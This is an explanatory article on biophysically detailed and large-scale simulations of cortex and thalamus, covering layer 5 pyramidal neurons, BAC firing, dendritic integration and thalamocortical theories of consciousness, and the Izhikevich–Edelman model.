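# Large-Scale Simulations of Cortex and Thalamus, and Whether They Could Be Conscious

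## What do these simulations contain, and which theories of consciousness bear on them?

A large-scale brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the electrical activity of thousands to billions of model nerve cells, connected in patterns based on real brain tissue. Most such programs model the cerebral cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Some add the thalamus, a paired structure near the centre of the brain that exchanges signals with almost every part of the cortex. Researchers have built these simulations since the 1990s, mainly to test whether measurements of cells and connections are enough to reproduce the activity that electrodes record in animals. The best-known examples include Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman's thalamocortical model, the Blue Brain Project's reconstruction of a small piece of rat cortex, and the Allen Institute's models of mouse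 visual cortex.

Several theories of consciousness are based on the same cells and circuits that these programs simulate, which is why people ask whether a simulation could be conscious. Answering that question requires some anatomy, an understanding of what a model neuron is, and a version of each theory specific enough to compare with what the simulations contain.

### Cortex and thalamus

Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down. According to *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations* (Larkum, 2013), 70 to 80 per cent of cortical neurons are pyramidal neurons. These cells are excitatory, which means that when one fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse neurons use to signal, it makes the neurons it connects to more likely to fire. Each has two sets of dendrites, the branches that receive input. Basal dendrites spread around the cell body, while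 a single long apical dendrite rises towards the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft of fine branches.

The largest pyramidal neurons have their cell bodies in layer 5 and their tufts in layer 1, so one cell can collect input from nearly the whole depth of the cortex. Cells in the upper part of layer 5 (5A) send their output mainly to other cortical areas. Cells in the lower part (5B) also project out of the cortex, to the thalamus, the brainstem and the striatum.

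Long-range feedforward connections, which carry sensory information, end mostly in the middle layers, while feedback from other cortical areas and from much of the thalamus ends in the outer ones. Larkum reports that only about a tenth of the synaptic inputs in layer 1 come from nearby neurons. The rest come from distant neurons and connect to the apical tufts, about as far from the cell body as an input can be.

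If the dendrite were a passive cable, a signal from the tuft would fade almost to nothing before it reached the cell body. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe how the dendrite compensates. The tuft has NMDA receptors, whose channels respond to the transmitter glutamate but pass current freely only once the local voltage has risen. Enough input to one branch can therefore set off a self-amplifying "NMDA spike". One NMDA spike rarely makes the cell fire, but NMDA spikes on several branches can together trigger a calcium spike in a zone dense in calcium channels, near the point where the apical trunk first divides. In tissue slices, a calcium spike can last up to 50 milliseconds, long enough to drive a burst of two to four ordinary spikes at the cell body, at about 200 per second.

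Most of the remaining cortical neurons are inhibitory, meaning they make their targets less likely to fire. Some act on or near the cell body. Others, such as Martinotti cells and neurogliaform cells, act on the dendrites of pyramidal neurons and can suppress a calcium spike without preventing the rest of the cell from responding.

The thalamus has many separate nuclei. First-order nuclei get their main driving input from the senses, such as the lateral geniculate nucleus, which passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Higher-order nuclei get theirs from layer 5B of the cortex and send their output back to the cortex. A much-studied example is the posteromedial nucleus in rodents, which is part of the whisker system. Anatomists also classify thalamic cells by type. Core cells project to the middle layers of one particular area, while matrix cells project widely to the upper layers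 of many areas. The two classifications only partly overlap, and *Dendritic Integration Theory* (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020) mentions single thalamic neurons that end in layer 4 of one area and in layers 1, 5 and 6 of another.

The reticular nucleus is a thin shell of inhibitory cells around the thalamus. It receives branches from the fibres running in both directions between thalamus and cortex. By inhibiting thalamic cells, it can switch them between steady firing and rhythmic bursts.

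### Three levels of model neuron

A modeller has to decide how much detail to include in each neuron. The option that needs the least computation is a point neuron, which has no spatial extent. It adds up all its inputs, and when the total crosses a threshold, it emits a spike and resets. A point neuron can fire in realistic patterns, but it has no apical dendrite, so it adds feedback and feedforward input into the same total.

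Compartmental models divide the neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage. For compartment $i$ the standard equation is

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_{L}(V_i-E_L)-\sum_k g_k(V_i,t)\,(V_i-E_k)-\sum_s g_s(t)\,(V_i-E_s)+\sum_j g_{ij}(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

On the left, $V_i$ is the voltage across the membrane and $C_i$ is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge; a larger capacitance makes the voltage change more slowly. Every term on the right is a current. The leak term, with conductance $g_L$, pulls the voltage towards a resting value $E_L$. The sum over $k$ covers the ion channels, with one term for each type (sodium, potassium, calcium and so on). Each term pulls the voltage towards that channel's reversal potential $E_k$, the voltage at which its current changes direction. Each conductance $g_k$ also changes with the voltage, and this feedback produces spikes. The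 sum over $s$ covers the synapses, whose conductances increase when a spike arrives from another cell (for NMDA receptors, $g_s$ also depends on voltage). The sum over $j$ is the current that flows in from neighbouring compartments, and $I_i$ is the current an experimenter injects through an electrode.

The term with $g_{ij}$ makes dendrites matter. Suppose there are two passive compartments, a dendrite held at 10 millivolts above rest and a cell body whose only input comes through the link between them. At steady state, the left-hand side is zero and the cell body rises by $10\,g_{ij}/(g_{ij}+g_L)$ millivolts. If its leak is nine times the size of the link, it rises by one millivolt. The dendrite can thus be strongly active while the cell body's voltage barely changes, unless voltage-dependent channels along the way regenerate the signal. A point neuron cannot represent this difference in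 voltage.

Reduced compartmental models keep two or three segments, enough to give the apical tuft and the cell body separate voltages. Larkum describes a three-compartment version that replaces the details of the channels with a few rules about thresholds. Models with full morphology have hundreds of compartments. To build one, researchers trace the branches of a stained neuron under the microscope, divide the tracing into compartments, and adjust the density of each channel until the model responds like a recorded cell. A biophysically detailed simulation is a network of these full-morphology neurons.

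"Detailed" here means electrically detailed. These simulations usually leave out metabolism, so model neurons never run short of energy. They also usually omit gene expression, protein production, the glial cells that surround neurons, the blood supply, and most of the chemical signalling inside the cell. Individual projects have added some of these, but a simulation can be called detailed without any of them. To reproduce the effect of a neuromodulator, a chemical such as acetylcholine that changes how neurons respond, modellers usually alter a conductance or a threshold by hand.

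That shortcut bears on a point that one of the theories depends on. Suzuki and Aru attribute the link between dendrite and cell body to metabotropic receptors, which open no channel themselves but act through a chain of reactions inside the cell. Some of these receptors release calcium from internal stores, and they suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that this release regulates the link. A model can reproduce the electrical result without including any of the chemistry. Whether that omission matters depends on what kind of claim the theory makes.

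### State, contents and experience

Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to taste coconut or feel an itch. *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (Storm, Klink and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Ned Block in distinguishing it from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. A program can clearly make information available for report, but nobody takes a printout of its variables as a sign of experience. The open question for a simulation is therefore whether there would be anything it is like to be that system.

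Researchers also distinguish between being conscious at all and being conscious of something in particular. Wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and anaesthesia are states of consciousness, while the taste of coconut is one of its contents. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* that laboratories have mostly studied the two separately, looking to the thalamus for the state and to the cortex for the contents, although nobody can taste coconut while unconscious. Their proposal began as an attempt to explain why the two go together.

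### The theories as claims about mechanism

Dendritic integration theory, which Aru, Suzuki and Larkum proposed in 2020, ties consciousness to how individual layer 5 pyramidal neurons combine their inputs. Their basal dendrites receive feedforward data, and their apical dendrites receive context in the form of feedback, expectation and memory. When both arrive together, the cell can fire a burst of spikes through a mechanism called BAC firing. Bursts from layer 5B excite the higher-order thalamus, which projects diffusely to much of the cortex. These projections return to layers 1 and 5A, where they reach the apical dendrites of the same population. Thalamic input also helps maintain apical–somatic coupling, which lets signals in the apical dendrite influence the cell body. If this coupling fails, as it does in rodents under several anaesthetics, the cortex can still process signals locally,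 but activity in the larger loop stops and, according to the theory, so does experience.

Aru and colleagues predict that cortical processing that bypasses layer 5 pyramidal neurons is unconscious, however elaborate. Bachmann and colleagues add that a cortical area's role in consciousness depends on its exchange of signals with the higher-order thalamus, not on anything special about the area itself. They also use the travel time around the loop between cortex and thalamus to explain backward masking, in which a second image shown 50 to 70 milliseconds after a first can keep the first from reaching awareness. The first image starts the loop, but by the time activity returns from the thalamus, the second image has arrived in the cortex and benefits from that activity instead.

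The theory has been stated in weaker and stronger forms. Suzuki and Aru call the receptors in the apical dendrites a "switch", which makes coupling a condition for consciousness in mammals but leaves open what else consciousness needs. In a much stronger formulation from 2023, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Dendritic Integration Theory*, consciousness is "heavily influenced by, or possibly even synonymous with," the integration of the two streams. The evidence supports the weaker form better. It consists largely of experiments in which rodents lose or regain some response when coupling changes, and a switch would produce that pattern whether or not it was consciousness itself.

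Suzuki and Aru also acknowledge older findings that are difficult for the theory to explain. Cats and rats without a cortex behave, with minor exceptions, like intact animals, and surgeons have removed large parts of the cortex from epileptic patients without abolishing consciousness. The theory's defenders cannot rely heavily on the reply that behaviour does not prove experience, because their own case for perception depends on whether mice lick when a whisker moves.

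Dendritic integration theory is a recent addition to the older family of thalamocortical theories, which Aru and colleagues define as saying that experience arises from the interplay of thalamus and cortex rather than from any particular cortical region. Bachmann and colleagues collect the evidence for these theories. In one experiment, stimulating matrix cells in a single thalamic nucleus woke mice from both deep sleep and anaesthesia. Damage to the diffusely projecting parts of the thalamus often abolishes or distorts consciousness in patients whose sensory pathways still work. A standing objection is that changes in the thalamus may only follow changes in the cortex. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus has only partly restored consciousness in patients and anaesthetised monkeys, so thalamic drive alone does not seem to be enough.

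The version that has most influenced simulation is the dynamic core, which Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed in 1998. They observed that each conscious experience is unified, yet differs from a vast number of others that might have occurred, and they looked for a neural process with the same two features. As Storm and colleagues summarise the proposal, a group of neurons contributes to experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster, a set of cells bound together within hundreds of milliseconds by re-entrant signalling, which is continual two-way exchange between areas. The cluster must also be capable of many different activity patterns. These conditions exclude neurons in a seizure, which interact strongly but all do much the same thing, and the cerebellum, whose many modules hardly interact. The core is a process whose membership shifts from moment to moment, and Edelman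 and Tononi expected to find it mainly in the thalamocortical system. Tononi later developed the idea into integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's physical cause–effect structure.

The dynamic core hypothesis does not require dendrites, so a network of point neurons with enough two-way connections could in principle satisfy it. Such a network cannot satisfy dendritic integration theory, because point neurons have no dendrites. Storm and colleagues, who include two of the originators of dendritic integration theory, argue that the theories are compatible and that apical–somatic coupling may be the cellular mechanism for large-scale integration in the brain. They may be right, but then evidence that this coupling matters would support every theory that relies on such integration, and could not by itself show that a system that integrates by other means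 needs dendrites.

All of these theories also presuppose that the thalamocortical system is in a waking state (or, for dreams, something close to it) and stays there. In animals, this state depends on neuromodulators from the brainstem and the base of the forebrain. Bachmann and colleagues want to explain continuity by constant reverberation between thalamus and cortex, and a loop that completes once and dies away would not produce that continuity.

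As requirements on a physical system, or on a simulation of one, the theories come to this:

- apical dendrites that can produce calcium spikes, and so influence the cell body from a distance (dendritic integration theory);
- thalamic gating of apical–somatic coupling, so that activity in the higher-order thalamus helps to decide whether apical input reaches the cell body (dendritic integration theory);
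- re-entrant thalamocortical loops, in which cortex excites thalamus and thalamus excites cortex in return (thalamocortical theories generally, with the dynamic core adding that the activity must be both integrated and highly varied);
- a sustained waking regime, in which such activity continues without collapsing into silence, seizure or the slow rhythms of deep sleep (a condition that all of them share).

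## Can a simulated layer 5 neuron combine its two streams of input as a real one does?

Dendritic integration theory depends on back-propagating action potential activated calcium spike (BAC) firing, the burst that a layer 5 pyramidal neuron can produce when its two streams of input arrive together. Models reproduce BAC firing well under the conditions of its discovery, in a quiet slice of rat cortex. It is less clear how much of it still occurs in a busy network.

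### The discovery of BAC firing

In *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999) used brain slices from rats four to eight weeks old. They attached up to three glass electrodes to a single layer 5 neuron, at the cell body and along the apical dendrite, so they could inject current at either end and record the voltage at both. They shaped the dendritic current to rise and fall like a natural synaptic potential.

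In one neuron, a current peaking at 0.3 nanoamperes, injected into the dendrite 770 micrometres from the cell body, raised the voltage at the cell body by only 1.4 millivolts, far too little to make the cell fire. A current pulse at the cell body alone produced one spike. When the dendritic current began 5 milliseconds after that pulse, the two together produced a calcium spike in the dendrite and a burst of spikes. Without the pulse, the dendrite needed 1.2 nanoamperes, four times as much, to generate a similar calcium spike.

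The burst develops in four steps:

1. Input near the cell body sets off an ordinary sodium spike at the start of the axon.
2. The spike travels down the axon and also backwards up the apical dendrite, where it becomes smaller and broader. A single back-propagating spike does not cause a calcium spike.
3. If input has already raised the voltage in the upper dendrite, or does so within a few milliseconds, the two effects together cross the threshold for a calcium spike.
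4. The calcium spike drives enough current down to the cell body to trigger one or two more sodium spikes.

All 27 neurons that Larkum and colleagues tested behaved this way, firing two or three spikes at about 100 per second. On average, the back-propagating spike halved the dendritic current needed to reach threshold. The threshold was lowest 5 milliseconds after the spike and rose steeply after that. Between 10 and 130 milliseconds after the spike, the dendrite was slightly harder to excite than if the cell had not fired.

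Inhibition could cancel the burst without preventing the first spike. In all five pairs of connected cells, one spike from a single inhibitory neuron blocked the calcium spike, although it changed the dendritic voltage by less than a millivolt in the pair illustrated. Stronger inhibition blocked BAC firing for up to 400 milliseconds. When the experimenters stimulated fibres in layer 1 instead of injecting current, only three of ten neurons produced a full calcium spike until drugs weakened the inhibition. Larkum and colleagues suspected that without this inhibition, cells in an interconnected cortex would burst continuously.

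Calcium spikes also occur outside brain slices. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports large calcium signals in the apical dendrites of intact rat cortex during whisker stimulation. These signals are evidence for the calcium spike, but not for the 5-millisecond timing rule.

### Fitting one model to two kinds of firing

For a decade, a model could reproduce either BAC firing or the regular spikes that a steady current produces at the cell body, but not both. Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) set out to build one that did both in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*. They divided the traced shape of a cell from a 36-day-old rat into about 200 compartments and added ten ionic currents, taking the speeds at which the channels open and close from published measurements.

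Fast sodium channels in the cell body and apical dendrite generate spikes and carry them upwards, and several types of potassium channel bring the voltage back down. A current called $I_h$, which weakens signals as they spread along the dendrite, grows exponentially with distance from the cell body. The apical dendrite also has two types of calcium channel, one that opens at low voltages and one that opens at high voltages. In what modellers call the hot zone, 685 to 885 micrometres from the cell body, the low-voltage type is 100 times as dense as elsewhere on the apical dendrite, and the high-voltage type is 10 times as dense. The basal dendrites have only $I_h$ and a leak current.

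Hay and colleagues fitted 22 free parameters, mostly channel densities, to 20 features of recorded cells. Ten features described the spike train during a steady current, including its rate, regularity and the shape of each spike. The other ten described BAC firing, including the height and width of the calcium spike, the size of the back-propagating spike at two points on the dendrite, and the number of spikes at the cell body (one for somatic input alone and three for both inputs together).

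Hay and colleagues searched for parameters using multi-objective optimisation, which scores groups of features separately so that a good fit to one cannot offset a bad fit to another. An evolutionary algorithm started with 1,000 candidate sets of parameters, kept the better ones, varied them and repeated this for 500 generations. Each search took two to five days on 240 processor cores or on part of a supercomputer available to the Blue Brain Project. They accepted a model if its features fell within two or three standard deviations of the experimental averages.

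One model, fitted only to BAC firing, responded as follows:

| Input to the model | What happens in the dendrite | Spikes at the cell body |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 nanoamperes at the cell body for 5 milliseconds | The spike travels back, with no calcium spike | 1 |
| 0.5 nanoamperes at the apical dendrite | The voltage rises by 14 millivolts (2.5 at the cell body) | 0 |
| Both, 5 milliseconds apart | A calcium spike | 3 |
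| 2.5 nanoamperes at the apical dendrite alone | A calcium spike | 2 |

The two weaker inputs produce one spike in total when they arrive separately, but three when they arrive together. A point neuron could not produce the extra spikes this way, because it would receive the dendritic input as an extra 2.5 millivolts and has no second place where a spike could start.

The same model fired too slowly when it received a steady current. The search had found 899 acceptable models of BAC firing and 52 of steady firing, but a model that reproduced one did not necessarily reproduce the other. In one of the 52, even intense input to the dendrite could not produce a calcium spike. Fitting all 20 features at once also failed. Hay and colleagues therefore took the BAC-firing model that performed best with steady current, kept its dendritic parameters and refitted the cell body. This gave four models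 that reproduced both kinds of firing. In the one they chose, the spikes in a burst were 15 milliseconds apart, compared with an average of 10 in the recordings.

They then tested the model with a stimulus they had not used to fit it. In real cells, a rapid train of spikes at the cell body can set off a calcium spike without any input to the tuft if the train exceeds a critical frequency, on average about 100 spikes per second. The model's critical frequency was also about 100 spikes per second. So a single set of parameters can reproduce steady firing, BAC firing and the critical frequency, at least for a cell of this shape in a slice.

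### From electrodes to synapses

Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, tested whether the same mechanism exists in another species and part of the cortex. They found back-propagating spikes, calcium spikes and an average critical frequency of 90 per second in slices from adult mice. They adapted the Hay model by hand, increasing the low-voltage calcium conductance by a factor of 1.6 and making $I_h$ uniform along the dendrites. The adapted model had a critical frequency of 84 per second.

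Shai and colleagues next replaced the electrodes with simulated synapses, activated at random times within 100 milliseconds. Input to 175 basal synapses produced one spike, and input to 100 tuft synapses produced none. Together, the two inputs produced a burst of four spikes. When the researchers halved the calcium conductance in the apical dendrite, the combined input again produced only one spike.

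They summarised the results of many such runs in a formula. If $n_B$ basal and $n_T$ tuft synapses are active, the cell's output frequency is approximately

$$F=\frac{M(n_T)}{1+e^{-(n_B-T(n_T))}}$$

Here $M$ is the highest frequency the cell can reach, and $T$ is the number of basal inputs that brings it to half that frequency. Tuft input raises $M$ and lowers $T$, so context lets the cell respond more strongly and makes it more sensitive to data. This formula fitted the simulations better than formulas that added or multiplied the effects of the two streams, although its advantage shrank when the calcium conductance was low.

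Leleo and Segev (2021), in *Burst control*, found that either stream alone can produce a burst, so a burst does not always signal to the neurons downstream that both were active. They also used the Hay model, but placed the apical synapses on a quarter of the tuft instead of scattering them over the whole tuft. With activation times spread by about 10 milliseconds, some 60 tuft synapses produced a two-spike burst without basal input. Basal input alone produced bursts of two spikes with 150 to 200 synapses, and of three or four spikes with 200 to 300. Bursts driven mainly by the tuft were shorter and faster, at about 250 spikes per second, while those with strong basal input had three or more spikes at under 200 per second.

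Timing mattered too. With 50 basal and 30 tuft synapses, the burst disappeared when the spread of activation times reached 12 milliseconds. The coincidence rule therefore varies with how many inputs arrive, how closely they cluster on the dendrite and how well synchronised they are.

### The cell in an active network

A layer 5 neuron in a living rodent has around 10,000 synapses, and many of them are active at any time. Hay and colleagues first tried to imitate this by adding a steady current that brought the model close to its firing threshold. The range of delays that allowed BAC firing shrank from about 25 milliseconds to 5, but the burst grew to five spikes. The added current had inactivated some of the dendrite's sodium channels, so the back-propagating spike was about 15 millivolts smaller when it reached the hot zone. Earlier slice experiments with intense dendritic input did not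 find this narrowing. A steady current also lacks the random fluctuations of real synaptic input.

Chua and Morrison (2016), in *Effects of Calcium Spikes in the Layer 5 Pyramidal Neuron*, included those fluctuations. They reduced the cell to three compartments and gave each one 2,000 excitatory and 500 inhibitory inputs, each firing randomly about once a second. The standard version of their cell had no critical frequency. They adjusted a few parameters to give it one, but it disappeared when they turned on the background input. The test Hay and Shai used to check their models may therefore have little to do with how the cell works in the brain.

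This does not count against BAC firing itself, which needs one somatic spike plus tuft input, not a rapid train. Another of Chua and Morrison's results fits BAC firing less well. They compared how reliably cells with and without calcium spikes signalled that a group of inputs had arrived together. Calcium spikes helped a great deal when all the inputs arrived at the tuft, but much less when some also arrived at the cell body. Input near the cell body can make the neuron fire without help, whereas tuft input has little effect unless something amplifies it. In this setting, the main benefit of the calcium spike was to amplify tuft input, and combining the two streams was secondary.

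Input to the tuft can also influence firing when it isn't precisely timed. Larkum, Senn and Lüscher (2004) found in *Top-down Dendritic Input Increases the Gain of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons* that even weak, unsynchronised input to the tuft makes the cell's firing rate rise more steeply with input to the cell body. This may matter more for a theory about context than the 5-millisecond window, since feedback from distant areas is unlikely to arrive exactly on time.

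In a network, the effects of calcium spikes depend on where the synapses are. Chua and Morrison embedded a chain of neuron groups in a network of 8,100 excitatory and 2,025 inhibitory cells. When excitatory cells contacted only each other's tufts, activity travelled along the chain only if the cells could produce calcium spikes. When they contacted the cell bodies as well, calcium spikes let smaller groups pass the signal on, but stronger connections soon made the network unstable. Hay and Segev (2014), in *Dendritic Excitability and Gain Control in Recurrent Cortical Microcircuits*, connected fully detailed layer 5 cells in the pattern experiments had found and added realistic background input. Their circuit amplified brief signals from the thalamus, partly through BAC firing.

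Exploring how such networks behave by simulation is slow, because each combination of connection strengths needs its own run. Teasley and Ocker (2025), in *Field-theoretic approach to compartmental neuronal networks*, instead used mathematics from statistical physics to derive equations for the average activity. These equations become exact as the number of neurons approaches infinity. Each pyramidal cell has two compartments, as in Whyte and colleagues' simulation of a thalamocortical loop. The cell body fires at random, at a rate that depends on its voltage. Each spike has a probability $g$, which depends on the dendrite's voltage, of triggering a calcium spike and with it a burst.

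If the cells excite only each other's dendrites, the rate of calcium spikes $r_D$ satisfies

$$r_D = r_S\; g\big(E_D + J r_S + \beta J r_D\big)$$

where $r_S$ is the rate of somatic spikes (counting a burst once), $E_D$ is the external input to the dendrites, $J$ is the strength of the connections, and $\beta$ is the additional effect of a burst relative to a single spike. The function $g$ is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and equal to its input in between. Because $r_D$ appears on both sides, the equation can have more than one solution. Take $r_S = 0.5$, $J = 0.5$, $\beta = 6$ and $E_D = -0.5$. If no cell is bursting, the input to $g$ is $-0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$, so $g$ is 0 and no cell starts to burst. If every somatic spike leads to a burst, $r_D$ is 0.5 and the input is $-0.25 + 1.5 = 1.25$, so $g$ is 1 and the bursting continues. With the same external input, the network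 can settle into either state.

Inhibiting the dendrites can stop the bursting without changing the somatic spikes, and inhibiting the cell bodies can silence the pyramidal cells altogether. In finite networks the states are only temporarily stable, and random fluctuations can move the network between them.

The two states do not correspond well to a conscious and an anaesthetised cortex. In dendritic integration theory, anaesthesia breaks the link between dendrite and cell body. In Teasley and Ocker's model the link, $g$, never changes, and bursting stops because the dendrites receive too little input. The model also rules out calcium spikes that start without a somatic spike, which Leleo and Segev's simulations produced. Teasley and Ocker say it is still unknown whether their predictions hold for more detailed cells.

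### How far the fit can be trusted

A good fit does not show that a model has the right channels in the right places. The 899 models of BAC firing have similar values for some parameters, such as the density of sodium channels in the apical dendrite, but widely different values for others. The acceptable densities for each of the two apical calcium channels start at zero, which Hay and colleagues take as a sign that other channels can do the same job. Modellers call this degeneracy, and it is partly biological, since real neurons also reach similar behaviour with different mixtures of channels.

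Other research groups have placed the channels differently. *A quantitative description of dendritic conductances and its application to dendritic excitation* presents another model of the rat cell, which used a different procedure to fit recordings from the cell body and apical dendrite. According to a comparison in *Computational Modeling of Genetic Contributions to Excitability and Neural Coding*, its calcium channels have no hot zone, and their density falls steadily with distance from the cell body before levelling off. Two models can match on every response used to fit them and still respond differently when a drug blocks one channel. The exact mixture of channels may not matter for a theory that requires only apical–somatic coupling, but it matters a good deal for simulating anaesthesia, because drugs act on particular channels and receptors.

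The parameters are also specific to one cell's shape. When Hay and colleagues tried them in a second rat neuron, whose dendrite divided 100 micrometres farther from the cell body, somatic input alone set off a full burst. In a third neuron, whose dendrite divided only 200 micrometres from the cell body, the model did not even reproduce steady firing correctly, and a new parameter search found no good model of BAC firing. This is a practical problem for networks such as those of the Blue Brain Project and the Allen Institute, because they contain cells of many shapes.

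Nearly all of these data come from rodents, mostly from rat slices. Even within rat cortex, Ledergerber and Larkum (2012), in *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, found that the coincidence window differs between layers. The review *Local processors* describes a calcium-mediated spike in human cortical dendrites that lets one branch compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both. This is the opposite of BAC firing, which is triggered when two inputs coincide. A human neuron may well do both in different parts of its dendrites, but a model fitted to rat recordings cannot show how they interact.

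The models also lack the chemical control of coupling that Suzuki and Aru regard as the switch. The Hay model includes the M-current, a potassium current that acetylcholine suppresses in real neurons through metabotropic receptors, but it has a fixed density of channels and no receptors or acetylcholine. Shai and colleagues come closer, because they treat their cut in calcium conductance as an imitation of neurogliaform cells, which can block calcium channels in the tuft through metabotropic GABA receptors. But they made the cut by hand before each run. According to dendritic integration theory, input from the higher-order thalamus would have to make that change in the brain while the cell was working.

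## What did the Izhikevich–Edelman thalamocortical model show?

The Hay model takes a lot of computing for a single neuron. For their *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) needed a neuron model that took much less, because they simulated a whole cortex and thalamus, with dendrites on every cell, on a cluster of 60 processors. Most of their simulations had one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. The network kept itself active without any input and produced rhythms and waves that look like those of real brains. Izhikevich and Edelman mostly judged this likeness qualitatively, so it is harder to say how close it is.

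Edelman had already worked on a smaller model, which Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) described in two papers titled *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*. The first dealt with how fast synchronous rhythms emerge from cortical layers and thalamocortical loops. In the second, they tested the role of synchrony by disturbing the timing of spikes. Izhikevich and Edelman criticized earlier models for concentrating on local circuits and leaving out multiple cortical regions, the connections between them, and synaptic plasticity (lasting changes in the strength of synapses). Ramezanian-Panahi, Abrevaya and colleagues (2022), in the review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, call the 2008 model the first attempt to reconstruct the whole cortex.

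### Human tracts, cat circuits and rat spikes

The model's large-scale layout came from scans of human brains. Diffusion tensor imaging, a form of MRI, measures the directions in which water diffuses through tissue. Water moves most easily along nerve fibres, so software can trace the larger bundles of white matter from the scan. Izhikevich and Edelman used two such scans, one of Izhikevich's own brain. They placed model cells on the folded cortical surface and connected distant areas along the traced bundles. The length of each fibre determined how long a spike took to arrive, up to 20 milliseconds. They also shrank all distances by a factor of four to bring the density of neurons closer to that of real tissue, which made the cortex 40 millimetres across.

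The wiring between cortical layers came from reconstructions of single neurons in cat visual cortex. The model's cortex has eight types of excitatory cell and nine types of inhibitory cell, and every cortical area has essentially the same circuit. The thalamus adds five more types, for a total of 22: one excitatory and one inhibitory type in the specific nuclei, which serve particular cortical areas, the same pair in the nonspecific nuclei, and the inhibitory cells of the reticular nucleus.

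All thalamic axons in the model branch in patterns similar to those reported for the lateral geniculate nucleus, a first-order relay. The model's nonspecific nuclei may therefore lack the diffuse projection to the upper layers that dendritic integration theory requires.

The way each type of cell fires came from recordings in slices of rat brain.

### The equations

Izhikevich had designed a neuron model that reproduces firing patterns without simulating the ion channels that cause them. It has two variables. In the form with physical units, which *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* also uses, the equations are

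$$C\frac{dv}{dt} = k(v-v_r)(v-v_t)-u+I$$

$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\big[b(v-v_r)-u\big]$$

and when $v$ reaches $v_{peak}$, the program records a spike and resets both variables:

$$v \leftarrow c, \qquad u \leftarrow u+d$$

Here $v$ is the membrane voltage in millivolts, $t$ is time, $C$ is the capacitance, $v_r$ is the resting voltage and $v_t$ is the threshold voltage. $I$ is the current arriving from synapses and neighbouring compartments. The recovery variable $u$ represents the combined effect of all voltage-dependent currents, and a positive $u$ pushes the voltage down. The parameter $k$ sets how sharply the voltage accelerates, $a$ sets how quickly $u$ changes, and $b$ sets how strongly $u$ follows the voltage below threshold. After a spike, the voltage resets to $c$ and $u$ increases by $d$, which usually makes the next spike harder to trigger.

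Suppose that $k = 1$, $v_r = -60$ and $v_t = -40$, with $u$ and $I$ both at zero. At $-50$ millivolts the product is $10 \times (-10) = -100$, so the voltage falls back towards rest. At $-35$ it is $25 \times 5 = 125$, so the voltage rises, and the higher it gets, the faster it rises. This accelerating rise is the spike, and $v_{peak}$, typically about +50 millivolts, only marks its top. If an earlier spike has left $u$ at 125, the voltage has to pass $-35$ instead of $-40$ to set off another spike. The effective threshold therefore depends on the cell's recent activity, as it does in real neurons.

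Changing the parameters gives different types of cell. Pyramidal neurons fire regularly, although some of them burst when their dendrites receive input. Basket cells, which are inhibitory, fire fast and steadily. Another group, including the Martinotti cells, fires at a low threshold. Izhikevich and Edelman show simulated and recorded voltage traces side by side, and they look alike. The model is simpler because $u$ combines all the channels, but this leaves no separate calcium conductance or $I_h$ for a modeller to change.

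### Dendrites that fire and learn

Each dendritic compartment follows the same two equations as the cell body. A neuron has at least one apical compartment in every cortical layer its dendrite reaches, and the program adds compartments until none has more than 40 synapses. Neurons have about 500 synapses on average, so they average at least a dozen compartments each.

A single excitatory input usually raises the voltage of its compartment by less than 10 millivolts and the voltage of the cell body by less than 1 millivolt. Three or four full-strength synapses active together in the same compartment can set off a local spike, which may travel to the cell body and make it fire once or in a burst. The same inputs are less effective when spread over several compartments. Spikes at the cell body can also travel back into the dendrites and trigger spikes there.

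These are some of the ingredients of BAC firing. Izhikevich and Edelman do not report testing whether inputs to the dendrite and the cell body that are each too weak to cause a burst can cause one when they arrive together. The dendrites in their 2008 model are also easier to excite than those in the Hay model, in which Leleo and Segev needed about 60 tuft synapses for a burst. Each synapse in the 2008 model effectively has the strength of many synapses.

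The model's synapses change on two timescales. Short-term changes last hundreds of milliseconds. Each spike multiplies a synapse's strength by a fixed factor, below one for synapses that weaken with use and above one for those that strengthen, and the strength then drifts back to normal. Lasting changes follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse typically strengthens if its input arrives shortly before the receiving cell fires and weakens if it arrives afterwards. Izhikevich and Edelman applied this rule to the dendritic compartment instead of the cell body, so a synapse in the tuft can change when its own branch fires, even if the neuron as a whole does not. Inhibitory synapses do not follow this rule.

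### Activity that sustains itself

With no spikes at the start, the network stays silent because no cell has any input. Izhikevich and Edelman first tried to start it with a few random spikes, but the activity died out within about a second. This happened regardless of the number of starting spikes, the initial strength of the synapses, or the size of the network, which they increased to as many as ten million neurons.

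They then imitated a kind of noise in real tissue, where synapses occasionally release transmitter without a spike. Every synapse released transmitter at random, once per second on average, for 30 minutes of model time, while plasticity changed the connections. The longer they left this noise on, the longer the activity continued after they switched it off. After 30 minutes of noise, the activity no longer died out. They ran the network for another 30 minutes without noise and used its final state as the starting point for most of their other experiments.

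Izhikevich had an explanation from earlier work. Axons have different delays, so if neuron A's signal takes 5 milliseconds longer than neuron B's to reach neuron C, the two arrive together only when A fires 5 milliseconds before B. Plasticity strengthens connections that take part in such sequences, so the network ends up with many groups of cells that fire in a fixed order, and these sequences can keep triggering one another. The effect appeared only in networks of more than 10,000 neurons.

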